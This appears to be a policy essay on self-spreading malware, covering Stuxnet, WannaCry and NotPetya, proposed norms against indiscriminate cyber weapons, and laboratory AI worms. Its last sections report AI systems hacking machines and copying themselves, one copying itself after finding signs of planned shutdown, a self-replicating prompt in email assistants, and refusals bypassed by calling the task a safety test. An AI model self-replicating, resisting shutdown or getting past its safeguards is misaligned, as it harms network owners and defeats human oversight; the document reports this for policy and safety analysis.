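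The case can also be seen as proof that even careful states lose control of a worm. They had a replica, skilled developers and several built-in limits, yet the worm still reached more than 155 countries and revealed its presence. Symantec calls the infections outside the target "collateral damage" and blames the worm's "promiscuous" methods of spreading, but adds that the attackers may have considered these methods necessary to reach the target. In that case, the attackers knew they might lose control of the spread and released the worm anyway.

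The first view is right about the payload, and the record of the 100,000 infected computers supports it, but it is less convincing as a description of the whole program. The owner of each of those computers had to find and remove hidden software. Until defenders took over the control servers, the attackers could also run any program on the infected machines that were online. Chevron and the others escaped damage because the attackers had no interest in using that access against them, which the owners could not have known when they found the worm.

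The spread was also partly the result of deliberate design choices. The makers had a version that spread only through Step 7 files, and they replaced it with one that could infect almost any office computer running Windows. They needed that reach once they had to work through contractors, because they could not predict which machines lay between a contractor's office and the plant. The worm checked for its target before delivering the payload, but not before copying itself. Such a check would have been difficult, because an office computer on the way to Natanz looked much like one on the way to any other industrial site.

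## WannaCry and NotPetya

Stuxnet's makers lost their exploits when analysts took the worm apart. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost some of its exploits in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them online. By the end of June, attackers had built them into two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Most accounts trace WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia.

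### The leaked exploits

Both worms used EternalBlue, a leaked exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. It gave an attacker control of an unpatched machine without any action by the user. Halstead and Righetti report that the NSA had kept the leaked tools for at least five years without disclosing them. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a month before the leak, so a fix was available before either worm spread.

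Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment. The dataset they use contains no major worm between 2009 and the leak, then two within months of it, which they count as evidence for their view that exploits are the main bottleneck. But thousands of hobbyists and criminals could download the same exploits, and none of them launched a worm on this scale. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge this and suggest that the exploits were useful for only about three months, until most owners had installed the patch, so less skilled attackers may have run out of time.

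The episode gives some support to both sides of the argument about capability limits. If a shortage of exploits is the main obstacle to building such worms, an AI system that can write exploits removes that obstacle, and limiting that ability would help keep it in place. But the NSA had held these exploits for years without any known damage of this kind. The damage came when other states built them into self-propagating malware and released it, which a conduct ban would forbid.

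### WannaCry

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. It was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. Each infected computer scanned its own network and the internet for other vulnerable machines. Within about seven hours the worm had infected some 230,000 computers, and the number was doubling roughly every 1.2 hours.

The best-documented harm was to the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which was not a specific target. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, found that WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. NHS England did not class the other 46 as infected, but they reported disruption. Many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, or could not get records from a trust that had done so. The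 worm also infected 595 general practices.

Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494, using the normal ratio of follow-up visits to first visits. At least 139 patients had an urgent appointment for suspected cancer cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, but the NHS did not count cancelled GP appointments or diverted patients.

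Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. The health service's IT body had sent trusts alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking them to install it. Some scanners were harder to protect because they ran on Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, and hospitals depended on the manufacturers to update them. The National Audit Office notes that properly managed firewalls would have protected both groups of machines from the worm. As in 1988, the response also damaged communications. Trusts that had switched off their email could not receive instructions from national bodies, and staff resorted to WhatsApp on their own phones.

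A British security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped most of the damage that evening. Before encrypting a computer's files, WannaCry tried to contact a gibberish web address, and if it reached a live site, it left the files alone. Nobody owned the address until Hutchins registered it for a small fee. By his own account, he halted the attack by accident. Of the 34 trusts locked out of devices, 29 were in two regions the worm reached early in the day. NHS England attributes this to timing rather than weaker security there.

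This kill switch did not protect files on computers whose firewalls blocked the address, because those computers could not receive the answer. Halstead and Righetti add that some network operators may have blocked the address because they thought it was part of the attack.

It is unclear why the makers included the check. Hutchins has pointed to flaws in the code as signs that the worm escaped before it was finished. Halstead and Righetti also think the makers may have wanted some control over the spread. If so, the makers built a switch that any stranger could operate, which Morris had tried to avoid.

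WannaCry also raised little money, with only about $250,000 sent to its payment addresses. The attackers could not match a payment to the computer it was meant to unlock, so even victims who paid had little reason to expect their files back.

### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, during the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine. The worm scrambled the part of the disk that a computer needs to start and displayed a false ransom demand. The attackers had no way to reverse the scrambling.

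The attackers entered through M.E.Doc, the most popular accounting program in Ukraine. According to Kaminska and colleagues, they stole an administrator's login details, took control of the server that distributed the program's updates, and hid a back door in an update, which customers installed as they would any other. Almost any organisation that filed taxes or did business in Ukraine might use M.E.Doc, including the local offices of multinational companies.

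From there NotPetya spread in two main ways. It used EternalBlue against unpatched machines, and it searched the memory of each infected computer for the login details of people who had used it. If one of them was an administrator, whose account usually works on many machines, the worm could log in to those machines and install itself with ordinary Windows management tools. This activity resembled routine maintenance. The March patch repaired a flaw in file sharing, so it could not stop the worm from logging in with a valid password.

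NotPetya, which spread years before anyone built an AI worm, was a partial exception to the rule that patching stops ordinary worms. A company that had installed every patch on every machine could still lose its whole network if one computer ran M.E.Doc and held an administrator's password.

The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine. The worm spread from there through the company's global network, and Maersk reported losing 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers. It came close to losing all its data. One backup of the system that controlled its network accounts survived in Ghana, because a power cut had taken that office offline shortly before the worm arrived.

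The damage was broader inside Ukraine. A senior official in the presidential administration said that about 10% of the country's computers failed that day and that half of those were beyond repair. Halstead and Righetti collect reports that NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one bank, 70% of those at the post office, and nearly every Windows machine in a group of hospitals. It also infected every Windows system in a US hospital network.

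NotPetya also harmed companies in Russia, which Halstead and Righetti think the attackers did not foresee. The attackers had started the worm in another country but apparently failed to protect businesses in their own. The size of the harm is unknown because the main study of NotPetya's costs left out Russian firms.

### What the worms cost

Halstead and Righetti put the economic damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. They present both figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the NotPetya figure is much better supported.

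*Pirates without borders* (2023), by Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, appears to be the only study of NotPetya's cost that explains its method. It starts with eight firms outside Ukraine and Russia that NotPetya hit directly, among them Maersk, FedEx and the drug maker Merck. These firms reported combined losses of $1.8 billion. The study then identifies 233 of their customers and compares their profits with those of unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. By a conservative estimate, the customers' profits fell by $7.3 billion, four times the direct loss. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

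These sums total $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars. The total may be too high, since some customers of affected firms may have bought from rivals instead, and some sales were only delayed. It may also be too low, since it omits governments and all Ukrainian companies, even though Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. Adding a rough allowance for these omissions raises the total to about $17 billion.

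A second method gives a much lower figure. Ukraine's finance minister claimed that NotPetya had cost his country 0.5% of its annual output, or about $1,100 per infected computer. Halstead and Righetti scaled that cost to the average income of each affected country and arrived at $2.6 billion worldwide. They give this estimate less weight because nobody can check the minister's claim. In the news article that reported the claim, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

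Dollar totals also understate the harm to Ukrainians. Incomes in Ukraine were a tenth or less of those in many other affected countries, so the same disruption caused a smaller loss in dollars. Kaminska and colleagues write that NotPetya did most of its damage outside Ukraine, which is plausible for financial losses but doubtful for the number of people affected.

For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti calculated an upper limit by assuming that each infection cost as much as one by NotPetya, about $17,000:

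230,000 × $17,000 ≈ $4 billion

The true cost was probably lower, because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. The paper's central estimate of $1 billion starts from a study that put the cost to English hospitals at about £6 million. It extrapolates from that to the whole NHS and then to the world, using assumptions that the paper calls highly subjective. The £6 million figure is also uncertain. The UK health department put the cost to the NHS at £92 million, more than 15 times as much, and the National Audit Office reported that the NHS had not calculated a total.

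Estimates for earlier worms are even less reliable. One widely used dataset lists more than $60 billion of damage for each of the email worms SoBig and MyDoom, but includes no calculations. Witnesses and sources at a 2003 congressional hearing gave estimates for SoBig ranging from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the largest figures come from a consultancy that kept its model secret and, according to its critics, profited from the attention. Halstead and Righetti would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

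### How much worse they could have been

WannaCry stopped early, and NotPetya did not use EternalBlue to spread between organisations' networks over the internet. Halstead and Righetti therefore asked what worst-case versions might have cost in 2017. They made three simple extrapolations and compared them with scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019.

| Assumption | Damage | Main weakness |
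|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps doubling for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores defenders and the shrinking supply of vulnerable machines |
| Every country loses 0.5% of its output, as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion | Rests on the finance minister's claim |
| NotPetya destroys 5% of all computers, at $500 each | $25 billion | Counts only the cost of new machines |
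| A ransomware worm spreads by email between companies (Lloyd's) | $85 billion to $193 billion | Lloyd's does not fully explain its calculations |

The third figure seems to contain a slip. Five per cent of two billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at $500 each would cost $50 billion. The correction does not change the overall picture.

In the first row, the number of infected machines after *t* more hours of unchecked doubling would be roughly

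230,000 × 2^(t/1.2)

This projection passes 400 million in the thirteenth hour, roughly the number of computers running a version of Windows that WannaCry could infect. Real growth would have flattened well before then, as Code Red's did, and owners would have patched or unplugged their machines. The cost per machine would also have fallen, because a company that has closed with a tenth of its computers down loses little more when the rest fail.

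Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst versions could have caused close to $100 billion in damage, but not much more. They are less sure that a worm could do as much today. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and security software has since improved at detecting a machine that suddenly starts contacting many others. But an attacker with an exploit for which no patch existed would still have an advantage that neither worm had in 2017.

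### Whether NotPetya was indiscriminate

Kaminska and colleagues call NotPetya indiscriminate by design, while Halstead and Righetti write that its makers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine. Both groups infer intent from how the worm worked, without testimony from the attackers.

Kaminska and colleagues note that the NotPetya attackers exposed thousands of networks at once by choosing M.E.Doc, which many civilian organisations used. The back door in M.E.Doc also collected the official registration number of each organisation that installed the software. The researchers take this as a sign that the attackers expected the worm to spread widely and wanted to know whom they had reached. The worm then used stolen passwords and EternalBlue to spread to as many machines as possible. Most important to their argument, NotPetya, unlike Stuxnet, did not check a computer before delivering its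 payload.

WannaCry used EternalBlue to attack machines across the internet, whereas NotPetya used it only inside networks it had already entered. Halstead and Righetti argue that a simple change would have let NotPetya spread worldwide, and that the attackers' decision not to make it points to a limited aim. The share of infections in Ukraine fits this reading, as does *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), in which Crosignani and colleagues write that the attack "inadvertently spread beyond its original target".

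The two accounts are compatible. The attackers probably did mean to hurt Ukraine in particular, but within Ukraine they made no attempt to spare hospitals, banks or the post office. They could have used the registration numbers to choose among their victims, but there is no sign that the worm did so.

The limit to Ukraine was also weak. It depended on where NotPetya started and how it spread, and it would have worked only if Ukrainian networks ended at the border. Maersk's network extended beyond Ukraine. If NotPetya had checked each computer's location before wiping it, Maersk's computers in other countries might have been spared, but a rule that required only such a check would have permitted the destruction in Ukraine.

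### The condemnations of February 2018

In February 2018, more than seven months after the attack, several governments jointly attributed NotPetya to Russia. On 15 February, the British government blamed the worm's "indiscriminate design" for its spread beyond its main targets in Ukraine. The White House called it a "reckless and indiscriminate cyber attack" and promised international consequences.

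Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, said in remarks outside the official statement that malware that "propagates recklessly, without bounds" also "violates every standard and expectation of proportionality and discrimination", and that responsible nations did not behave this way. He was objecting to uncontrolled spreading in general as well as to the damage in this case, so his remark is closer to a ban on self-propagation than either official text.

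The word "recklessly" is open to interpretation, however. A government could argue that Stuxnet's spread was careful rather than reckless because its payload was narrow. Bossert's objection would rule out NotPetya, but it might not rule out every worm that a state might want to use.

Proportionality and discrimination are terms from the law of armed conflict, but Bossert did not claim that Russia had broken that law. The governments had called NotPetya reckless and indiscriminate, but Kaminska and colleagues found in 2021 that no state had formally said it violated any principle of international law. They judge that the operation did not amount to a use of force, because it caused economic and data losses rather than injury or significant physical damage, and that the wartime rules on sparing civilians therefore did not apply.

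## Norms proposed against indiscriminate malware before AI agents

The condemnations of NotPetya borrowed terms from the law of armed conflict, which prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers and diplomats proposed norms that either adapted this rule for peacetime or were meant to restrain careless attackers in another way.

### Weapons that nobody can aim

The Tallinn Manual is the best-known attempt to apply the law of armed conflict to hacking. About twenty legal experts wrote it at the invitation of the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO research centre in Estonia. It records their reading of existing law and does not bind any government. Rule 105 of the second edition, from 2017, prohibits cyber weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. The rule covers a weapon if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective,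 or cannot limit its effects as the law requires, so that it strikes military and civilian systems alike.

The first edition, *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013), has the same rule, numbered 43. Under its commentary, malware breaks the rule if an attacker can aim it at a military network but it will inevitably spread into civilian networks and do harm the attacker cannot control. Spread that is harmless or merely annoying does not count. The experts' example was a worm like Stuxnet, which spreads widely through civilian systems but damages only specific enemy equipment. The German government has taken the same view.

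The experts had trouble thinking of a cyber weapon that would break the rule. They reasoned that even malware that cannot distinguish one machine from another could lawfully be used in a closed military network, where it would be unlikely to reach civilians. That assumes the network stays closed, but a worm can leave a closed network on a USB drive, just as Stuxnet entered one.

In CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, a worked example for military lawyers, whether a worm is lawful depends largely on what counts as "harm". An imaginary state builds a worm that searches civilian networks for a controller used in maintaining military equipment. Where it finds the controller, it makes the maintenance machines wreck the equipment. Everywhere else, it briefly slows the computer, tries to spread further and shuts itself off. Under the analysis, the worm is lawful as long as the slowdown is only an inconvenience,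 and a working kill switch counts in its favour. However, small inconveniences can add up, as they did with the Morris worm.

Rule 105 would not cover most worms, because the law of armed conflict applies only during an armed conflict, and states do most of their hacking in peacetime. A lawyer could argue that the rules did apply to NotPetya, at least to the damage inside Ukraine, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting. Kaminska and colleagues place NotPetya outside the wartime rules because it did not amount to a use of force, but whether an operation is a use of force is a separate question from whether it belongs to an existing war.

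A second obstacle is that the Tallinn experts did not regard the destruction of data as an attack unless it led to physical harm. NotPetya mainly destroyed data, so much of what it did would fall outside the rule even in a war. Under the broader reading France adopted in 2019, a wartime NotPetya would be an attack, because it is enough that a system can no longer provide its service, even temporarily.

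### A treaty, a declaration and a norm on botnets

A 2017 proposal called for a binding treaty, an International Cyberwar Convention. The treaty would let states develop and keep cyber weapons, since attackers and defenders use much of the same software, but it would restrict their use, for example by forbidding first use or attacks on civilian targets. It would apply to a state that deliberately used a cyber weapon to injure or kill people, or to seriously damage another state's strategic assets or critical infrastructure.

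Stuxnet is one of the clearest cases under that definition, because its makers set out to damage equipment of high strategic value. How far the worm spread makes no difference. The definition covers uncontrolled spread less well, because it depends on intended harm. If the makers of NotPetya did not mean to hit Maersk, the company's losses would be hard to include, although the attack on Ukraine would still qualify.

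Two arguments for the convention also support a ban on releasing worms. The first is that a treaty on use requires no inspection of arsenals, a reply to critics who say a cyber treaty can't be verified because states can hide their weapons. Such a treaty does require a reliable way to establish afterwards who carried out an attack, and the proposal includes a joint body to do that for states without the expertise. The second is that rules on conduct go out of date more slowly than lists of forbidden equipment, as shown by the bans on poison and asphyxiating gas in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, which have outlasted the weapons of their time. This is a reply to critics who say technology would soon overtake any treaty.

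Governments were more willing to sign declarations, such as the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which France launched in November 2018. The Paris Call acknowledges that malicious cyber activity in peacetime can cause "significant, indiscriminate or systemic harm" to people and critical infrastructure, and it welcomes calls to protect them better. However, that wording gives no test for deciding whether a particular worm is unacceptable.

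In 2019, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an independent group of former officials and experts, proposed a more specific norm. It said that neither states nor anyone else should commandeer the general public's computing resources "for use as botnets or for similar purposes". Kaminska and colleagues think "similar purposes" might cover NotPetya. It might also cover Stuxnet, which used computers of no interest to its makers to spread further.

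Of the proposals from these years, the botnet norm comes closest to a ban on propagation, because it prohibits taking over machines, whatever the attacker does with them next. But it would also forbid botnets built without a worm, and it would probably allow a worm that stayed inside a foreign army's network, since those computers do not belong to the general public.

### The sentence that failed to win consensus

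States discussed automated attacks at the United Nations in the same period. The Open-Ended Working Group, open to all member states, was preparing a report on how states should behave in cyberspace. In January 2020 Switzerland told the group that most cyber operations had been precise, but that attackers had recently used some tools "at random" and caused unintended harm.

According to Kaminska and colleagues, two early drafts of the report, from March and May 2020, listed the growing "automation and autonomy" of cyber operations among the threats that states had raised. Brazil, Ecuador and the Netherlands supported including the point. The Dutch government argued that once an operation runs and develops independently, the people who launched it no longer control it and so cannot ensure that it complies with international law.

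The final report of March 2021 contained only what every state could accept, and this sentence was not in it. The chair instead put the point in a separate summary of issues that several states had raised without reaching consensus. Later UN talks were to take up these issues. A second working group continued the talks from 2021 to 2025 and has been succeeded by a permanent body, the Global Mechanism.

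The sentence only recorded that some states were worried, without forbidding anything, and it still failed to win consensus. This suggests that a binding rule would be harder to agree on. Kaminska and colleagues take the episode and the statements on NotPetya as a sign that states are beginning to want a norm against indiscriminate operations. That is plausible, but they name only a few governments. The Dutch argument also points towards a stricter rule than the one they propose, because if the danger is that nobody controls the program after its launch, aiming the payload carefully removes only part of that danger.

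### A norm about the payload

Kaminska and colleagues propose a norm under which states would build their cyber operations in a way that keeps them from "indiscriminately inflicting damage". The norm would be voluntary and would apply to operations too minor to count as a use of force. Legal principles have been turned into voluntary norms before. In 2015, a group of government experts at the UN agreed eleven norms, some of which restate existing legal principles, such as a state's duty to take care that others do not suffer harm from its territory.

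Unlike Rule 105, the proposed norm applies in peacetime, counts damage to data, and does not classify targets as lawful or unlawful. A worm that wipes disks can therefore violate it without breaking any equipment, and a state complies if it aims the payload at a particular system, whatever that system is.

The wartime rules distinguish between a weapon's nature and its use. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier can use it unlawfully by firing into a crowd. Kaminska and colleagues argue that this distinction is meaningless for automated malware, because a worm's programmer writes the choice of targets into the code in advance, while a soldier makes that choice when firing. Knowing how a worm will behave therefore requires examining its design, which they recommend that states do before every launch.

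States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review new weapons for legality. Kaminska and colleagues reject that procedure as a model because it does not cover operations below the level of armed conflict and because lawyers could hardly repeat a full review each time somebody edits the software. They propose reviewing only whether the design limits uncontrolled harm.

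Such a review would also have difficulty with edits to the code. Some of the most consequential changes between Stuxnet's versions affected how the worm spread, and a reviewer who concentrated on the payload could have approved all of them. Outsiders would probably not see the review's results either. Schmitt notes that states need not disclose even the weapons reviews that the Protocol requires.

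### Stuxnet and NotPetya, stage by stage

In practice, much of the enforcement would have to rely on analysts taking the malware apart after an attack. To show that this can work, Kaminska and colleagues use terms from a public catalogue of attackers' techniques to compare how Stuxnet and NotPetya first got in, how they moved between machines, and what they did when they arrived.

| Stage | NotPetya | Stuxnet |
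|---|---|---|
| Entry | An update to accounting software used throughout Ukraine. The makers meant to enter thousands of networks. | A USB drive taken into the plant, and later five contractors. The makers meant to enter one network. |
| Movement | Stolen passwords and EternalBlue. The makers meant to reach every machine on those networks. | Several flaws in Windows. The makers most likely meant the worm to spread only inside Natanz. |
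| Impact | The payload ran on every machine. | The payload ran only under very specific conditions. |

They conclude that NotPetya violated the norm and Stuxnet complied with it. All three stages support the conclusion about NotPetya, but the conclusion about Stuxnet depends on the third.

The first version of Stuxnet fits Kaminska and colleagues' description of entry, but the later ones do not, because attackers who infect five outside companies mean to enter those companies' networks as well as the plant's. The evidence on movement is weaker still. The researchers infer what the makers wanted at that stage from the precision of the payload, so the spread is not independent evidence. The route through contractors also counts against their reading, because it required the worm to spread outside Natanz.

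They are open about this, and write that a worm's ability to copy itself does not on its own count against its makers.

### Testing the choice

Their norm therefore permits Stuxnet, which a ban on propagation would forbid. But the norm also covers some attacks that such a ban would not, at least in its broad form, which condemns any operation that does not aim its payload at a particular system. For example, NotPetya's makers could have used their control of the accounting program's updates to wipe the computers of customers who installed one, without using a worm.

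| | Payload checks for its target | Payload runs on any machine |
|---|---|---|
| Program copies itself | Stuxnet: only the propagation ban forbids it | NotPetya: both forbid it |
| Program does not copy itself | A single targeted break-in: neither forbids it | A disk-wiper sent out as an update: only the payload norm forbids it |

The main argument for judging malware by its payload is that this matches the record of damage. Stuxnet did no known damage outside Natanz, while NotPetya cost billions of dollars. A government might reasonably question giving up operations like Stuxnet in order to condemn ones like NotPetya.

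But some worms, including Morris's and Welchia, do harm just by spreading, and under the payload test there would be little to object to in either. Kaminska and colleagues do add in a footnote that "indiscriminate spread due to negligence" breaches the norm. Taken literally, that would cover the Morris worm and might cover Stuxnet too. The footnote is hard to reconcile with their main text, which treats spread alone as acceptable.

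The check on the payload can also fail. In CCDCOE's *Scenario 28*, a military team builds a self-spreading program to reach an enemy command system. The team adds a restriction that should keep the program inactive everywhere else, but expects a moderate chance that it will escape and have the same effect on civilian consoles, many of them in a third country. A reviewer before launch would see that the program had a target check, even though it might still disable those civilian consoles. Stuxnet's later versions carried a small risk of this kind because they contained an unfinished remnant of the valve attack.

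Kaminska and colleagues hold that an operation violates the norm if it turns out to be indiscriminate, whatever its makers intended and even if a coding error was the cause. The Tallinn experts excused unforeseeable malfunctions if the state had properly reviewed the weapon. The stricter standard gives attackers more reason to be careful, but a state may learn only after the damage whether it has complied.

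It is also unclear how narrow the target check has to be. A version of NotPetya that wiped only computers with Ukrainian settings would have had a way of distinguishing its targets. The requirement to aim at "a particular system" suggests that this would not be enough, but Kaminska and colleagues check the code only for whether some such mechanism exists. Because the norm does not rank targets, a worm that attacked only hospital computers would pass, and other norms would have to protect hospitals.

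A ban on propagation avoids these disputes. Analysts with a copy of the worm can usually establish that it installs itself on further machines, and they need not decide whether it was targeted precisely enough. But it also forbids operations whose developers designed the payload carefully, so states that value such operations have an obvious reason to prefer the norm to a ban.

### Rules for a careful worm

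A few months later, *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) proposed a middle course that would limit both the spread and the payload. The paper starts from two espionage campaigns. Russian hackers put a back door into software from the company SolarWinds, which gave them access to thousands of organisations, but they disabled it in nearly all of them without using it. Chinese hackers broke into every vulnerable Microsoft Exchange email server they could find and left back doors with easily guessed passwords, so that criminals could follow them in.

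Adams and colleagues regard the first campaign as more or less acceptable spying and the second as reckless. They doubt that rivals would accept a ban on a whole method of attack, since Russia and China have no reason to believe that the United States would give it up too. They think an agreement on how states conduct their operations is more realistic. They propose that states test their tools, choose targets carefully, avoid routing attacks through sensitive devices such as medical equipment, limit automation, prevent criminals from using their back doors, and supervise their own hackers.

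The rule on automation permits a worm only if it has clear boundaries on where it can go, its operator can stop it at any time, and it checks its surroundings so that it acts only against valid targets. Stuxnet met the third condition fairly well, but it had no effective boundary, and its operators could not send a stop command to computers without an internet connection. The rule would have prohibited the most carefully designed worm on record, even though the proposal is meant to be acceptable to states.

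The proposed norms also leave room for excuses. Adams and colleagues would judge a state on its behaviour over time, and write that no single misfire proves irresponsibility. That is sensible for a faulty back door on one server but lenient for a worm, because a single release can infect hundreds of thousands of computers in a day. DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, notes that the United States and the European Union agreed that the Exchange campaign was irresponsible, yet there is still no commonly accepted framework for deciding which cyberattacks are irresponsible.

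Adams and colleagues write that in almost all cases "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm", where "smarter" means having more checks built into its code. This was reasonable for the worms of 2021. Kaminska and colleagues could also fairly call the debate about AI in cyberattacks "relatively overhyped", since ordinary automation gave most attackers what they needed.

Both proposals assume that the programmer has settled the worm's behaviour before launch, so that a reviewer, or an analyst with a captured copy, can determine that behaviour from the code. An AI worm can work out its attack after it reaches a machine. Reviewers could learn from its code which model it uses, which tools it has and what instructions it carries, but not necessarily what it will do to the next computer. They would have to run it many times on a test network to observe its behaviour.

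## AI worms built in laboratories

Between 2024 and October 2026, several research groups tested self-copying AI programs under controlled conditions. The experiments differed in what the program copied, how it got into the next machine and where the AI model ran, though news reports tend to treat the results as one finding.

### A self-copying prompt and a copying test

In 2024 researchers at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built Morris II, a worm made of text and named after the Morris worm of 1988. Elgan, in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, describes how it spread between email assistants that use a language model to draft replies. The attacker sends an email containing a prompt, an instruction written for the model. The victim's assistant stores the email and later retrieves it as background for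 a reply. The prompt makes the model include personal data and a copy of the prompt in the reply, which can then infect the recipient's assistant. The researchers demonstrated this in a controlled setting with models that included ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, but did not try it on a public email assistant.

Morris II is not an AI worm in the sense used here, because its attack is fixed in advance and, as Guan and colleagues point out, the language model is mainly the thing it infects. It never takes over a computer. Anyone drafting a ban would have to decide whether a paragraph that copies itself into other people's mailboxes counts as a copy of a program.

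A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could copy themselves. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) report that 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A copy counted only if it ran separately from the original and had the same functions. The smallest successful models had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), small enough to run on a personal computer. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

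OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models shortly before and reported that those models could do only a few of the steps involved. Pan and colleagues ran their models with different software, which prompted them to plan three steps ahead, and published that software so that others could check the result. They mostly chose open-weight models because a copy of a system like ChatGPT would still depend on its maker's servers.

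The researchers gave the Fudan systems access to the target machine, so the systems did not have to break in. In a further test, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and in some trials it copied itself elsewhere without being told to. That would matter for a ban on release, which assumes that somebody launches the program. But the researchers designed the test to see whether this could happen, so it does not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

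### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues tested a worm that both breaks into machines and copies itself onto them. They built a network of 33 virtual machines designed to resemble a company's, with servers, workstations and small connected devices, and gave every machine at least one common weakness. These weaknesses were either catalogued software flaws, including the one that EternalBlue exploits, or basic security lapses, such as default passwords. The researchers started one copy of the worm, gave it no information about the other machines, and let it run for seven days without intervening. They repeated this 15 times.

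| Stage | Machines, average per run | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Worm identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Worm gained administrator access | 23.1 | 70% |
| Worm started a working copy | 20.4 | 62% |

TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the paper's claim that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network. But that figure is the share of correctly diagnosed machines that the worm went on to control (23.1 of 31.3). The paper's figure for copies, 61.8%, is based on all 33 machines.

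Only 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In about two-thirds of the failures, the agent had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique but had written faulty code. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different machine. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance, the chance of success within four attempts would be

1 − 0.56^4 ≈ 0.90

After a week the worm controlled only 70% of the machines, so its attempts were clearly not independent. It kept failing against the hard machines long after it had taken the easy ones, which lowered its success rate per attempt to 44%. When the researchers averaged over machines instead, the success rate was 52% for catalogued software flaws and 55% for weaknesses caused by carelessness.

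The worm was also slow. Each target required hundreds of queries to the language model, and reaching half of the network took about five days. The number of infected machines at first rose by roughly the same amount each day. If growth had been exponential, the five-day figure would imply a doubling about every 30 hours, compared with every 1.2 hours for WannaCry.

### Running the model on captured machines

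The worm was designed to run its open-weight model on captured machines and let copies on weaker machines use it, so the attacker pays nothing for computing power after the launch, however far the worm spreads. The model dates from 2025 and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. If a machine hosting it fails, the others take over its queries.

In the 15 main runs, however, the model ran on a shared pool of processors in the laboratory, not on captured machines. Every copy of the worm sent its queries to this pool because the researchers had 30 graphics processors and wanted to run several test networks at once. Five machines in each network stood in for machines with graphics processors, and the worm launched extra copies when it captured one. Guan and colleagues separately tested installing the model on machines with real processors, which worked in 68.8% of 32 attempts. They acknowledge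 that the spreading times in the main runs may be too short, because a real worm that began with one suitable machine might have had to wait for the model's answers.

The evidence for a worm that runs on stolen computing power comes from two tests. One showed that the worm spreads when it has a steady supply of computing power, and the other showed that it can usually set up a new supply. The two abilities would probably work together, but the published runs do not measure how fast or how reliably.

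Earlier evaluations had rated models of this size too weak for such attacks. Guan and colleagues credit the difference to the software around the model, which split the attack into stages, recorded what the agent found and supplied technical knowledge that the small model lacked. They wrote special tools for the copying step after the agent repeatedly made errors without them. With these tools, the agent copied itself to 88% of the machines it controlled.

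A regulator enforcing a capability limit would probably have passed the model if it was tested by itself, and a limit on computing power for training would not apply to the surrounding software. Guan and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test models together with such software. That would help, but evaluators can't test a model with every program that somebody might later write.

The agent also rewrote its own code several times when an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed. The researchers enforced containment from outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not reach it. They probed each machine directly to confirm that a copy was running, rather than relying on the worm's own logs.

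### Palisade's chain of copies

A month before the Toronto paper appeared, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether an agent could break into a server and copy a whole model onto it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave the agent the address of a server running a deliberately flawed web application. The agent had to find the flaw, obtain a login, transfer the model and its surrounding software, and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered queries.

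| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 33% | 27% |

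The two columns differ because some models refused the task. Air and colleagues left refusals out of their main results. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, because they found that describing the task as an exercise or a safety test could get round Qwen's refusals, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safety training.

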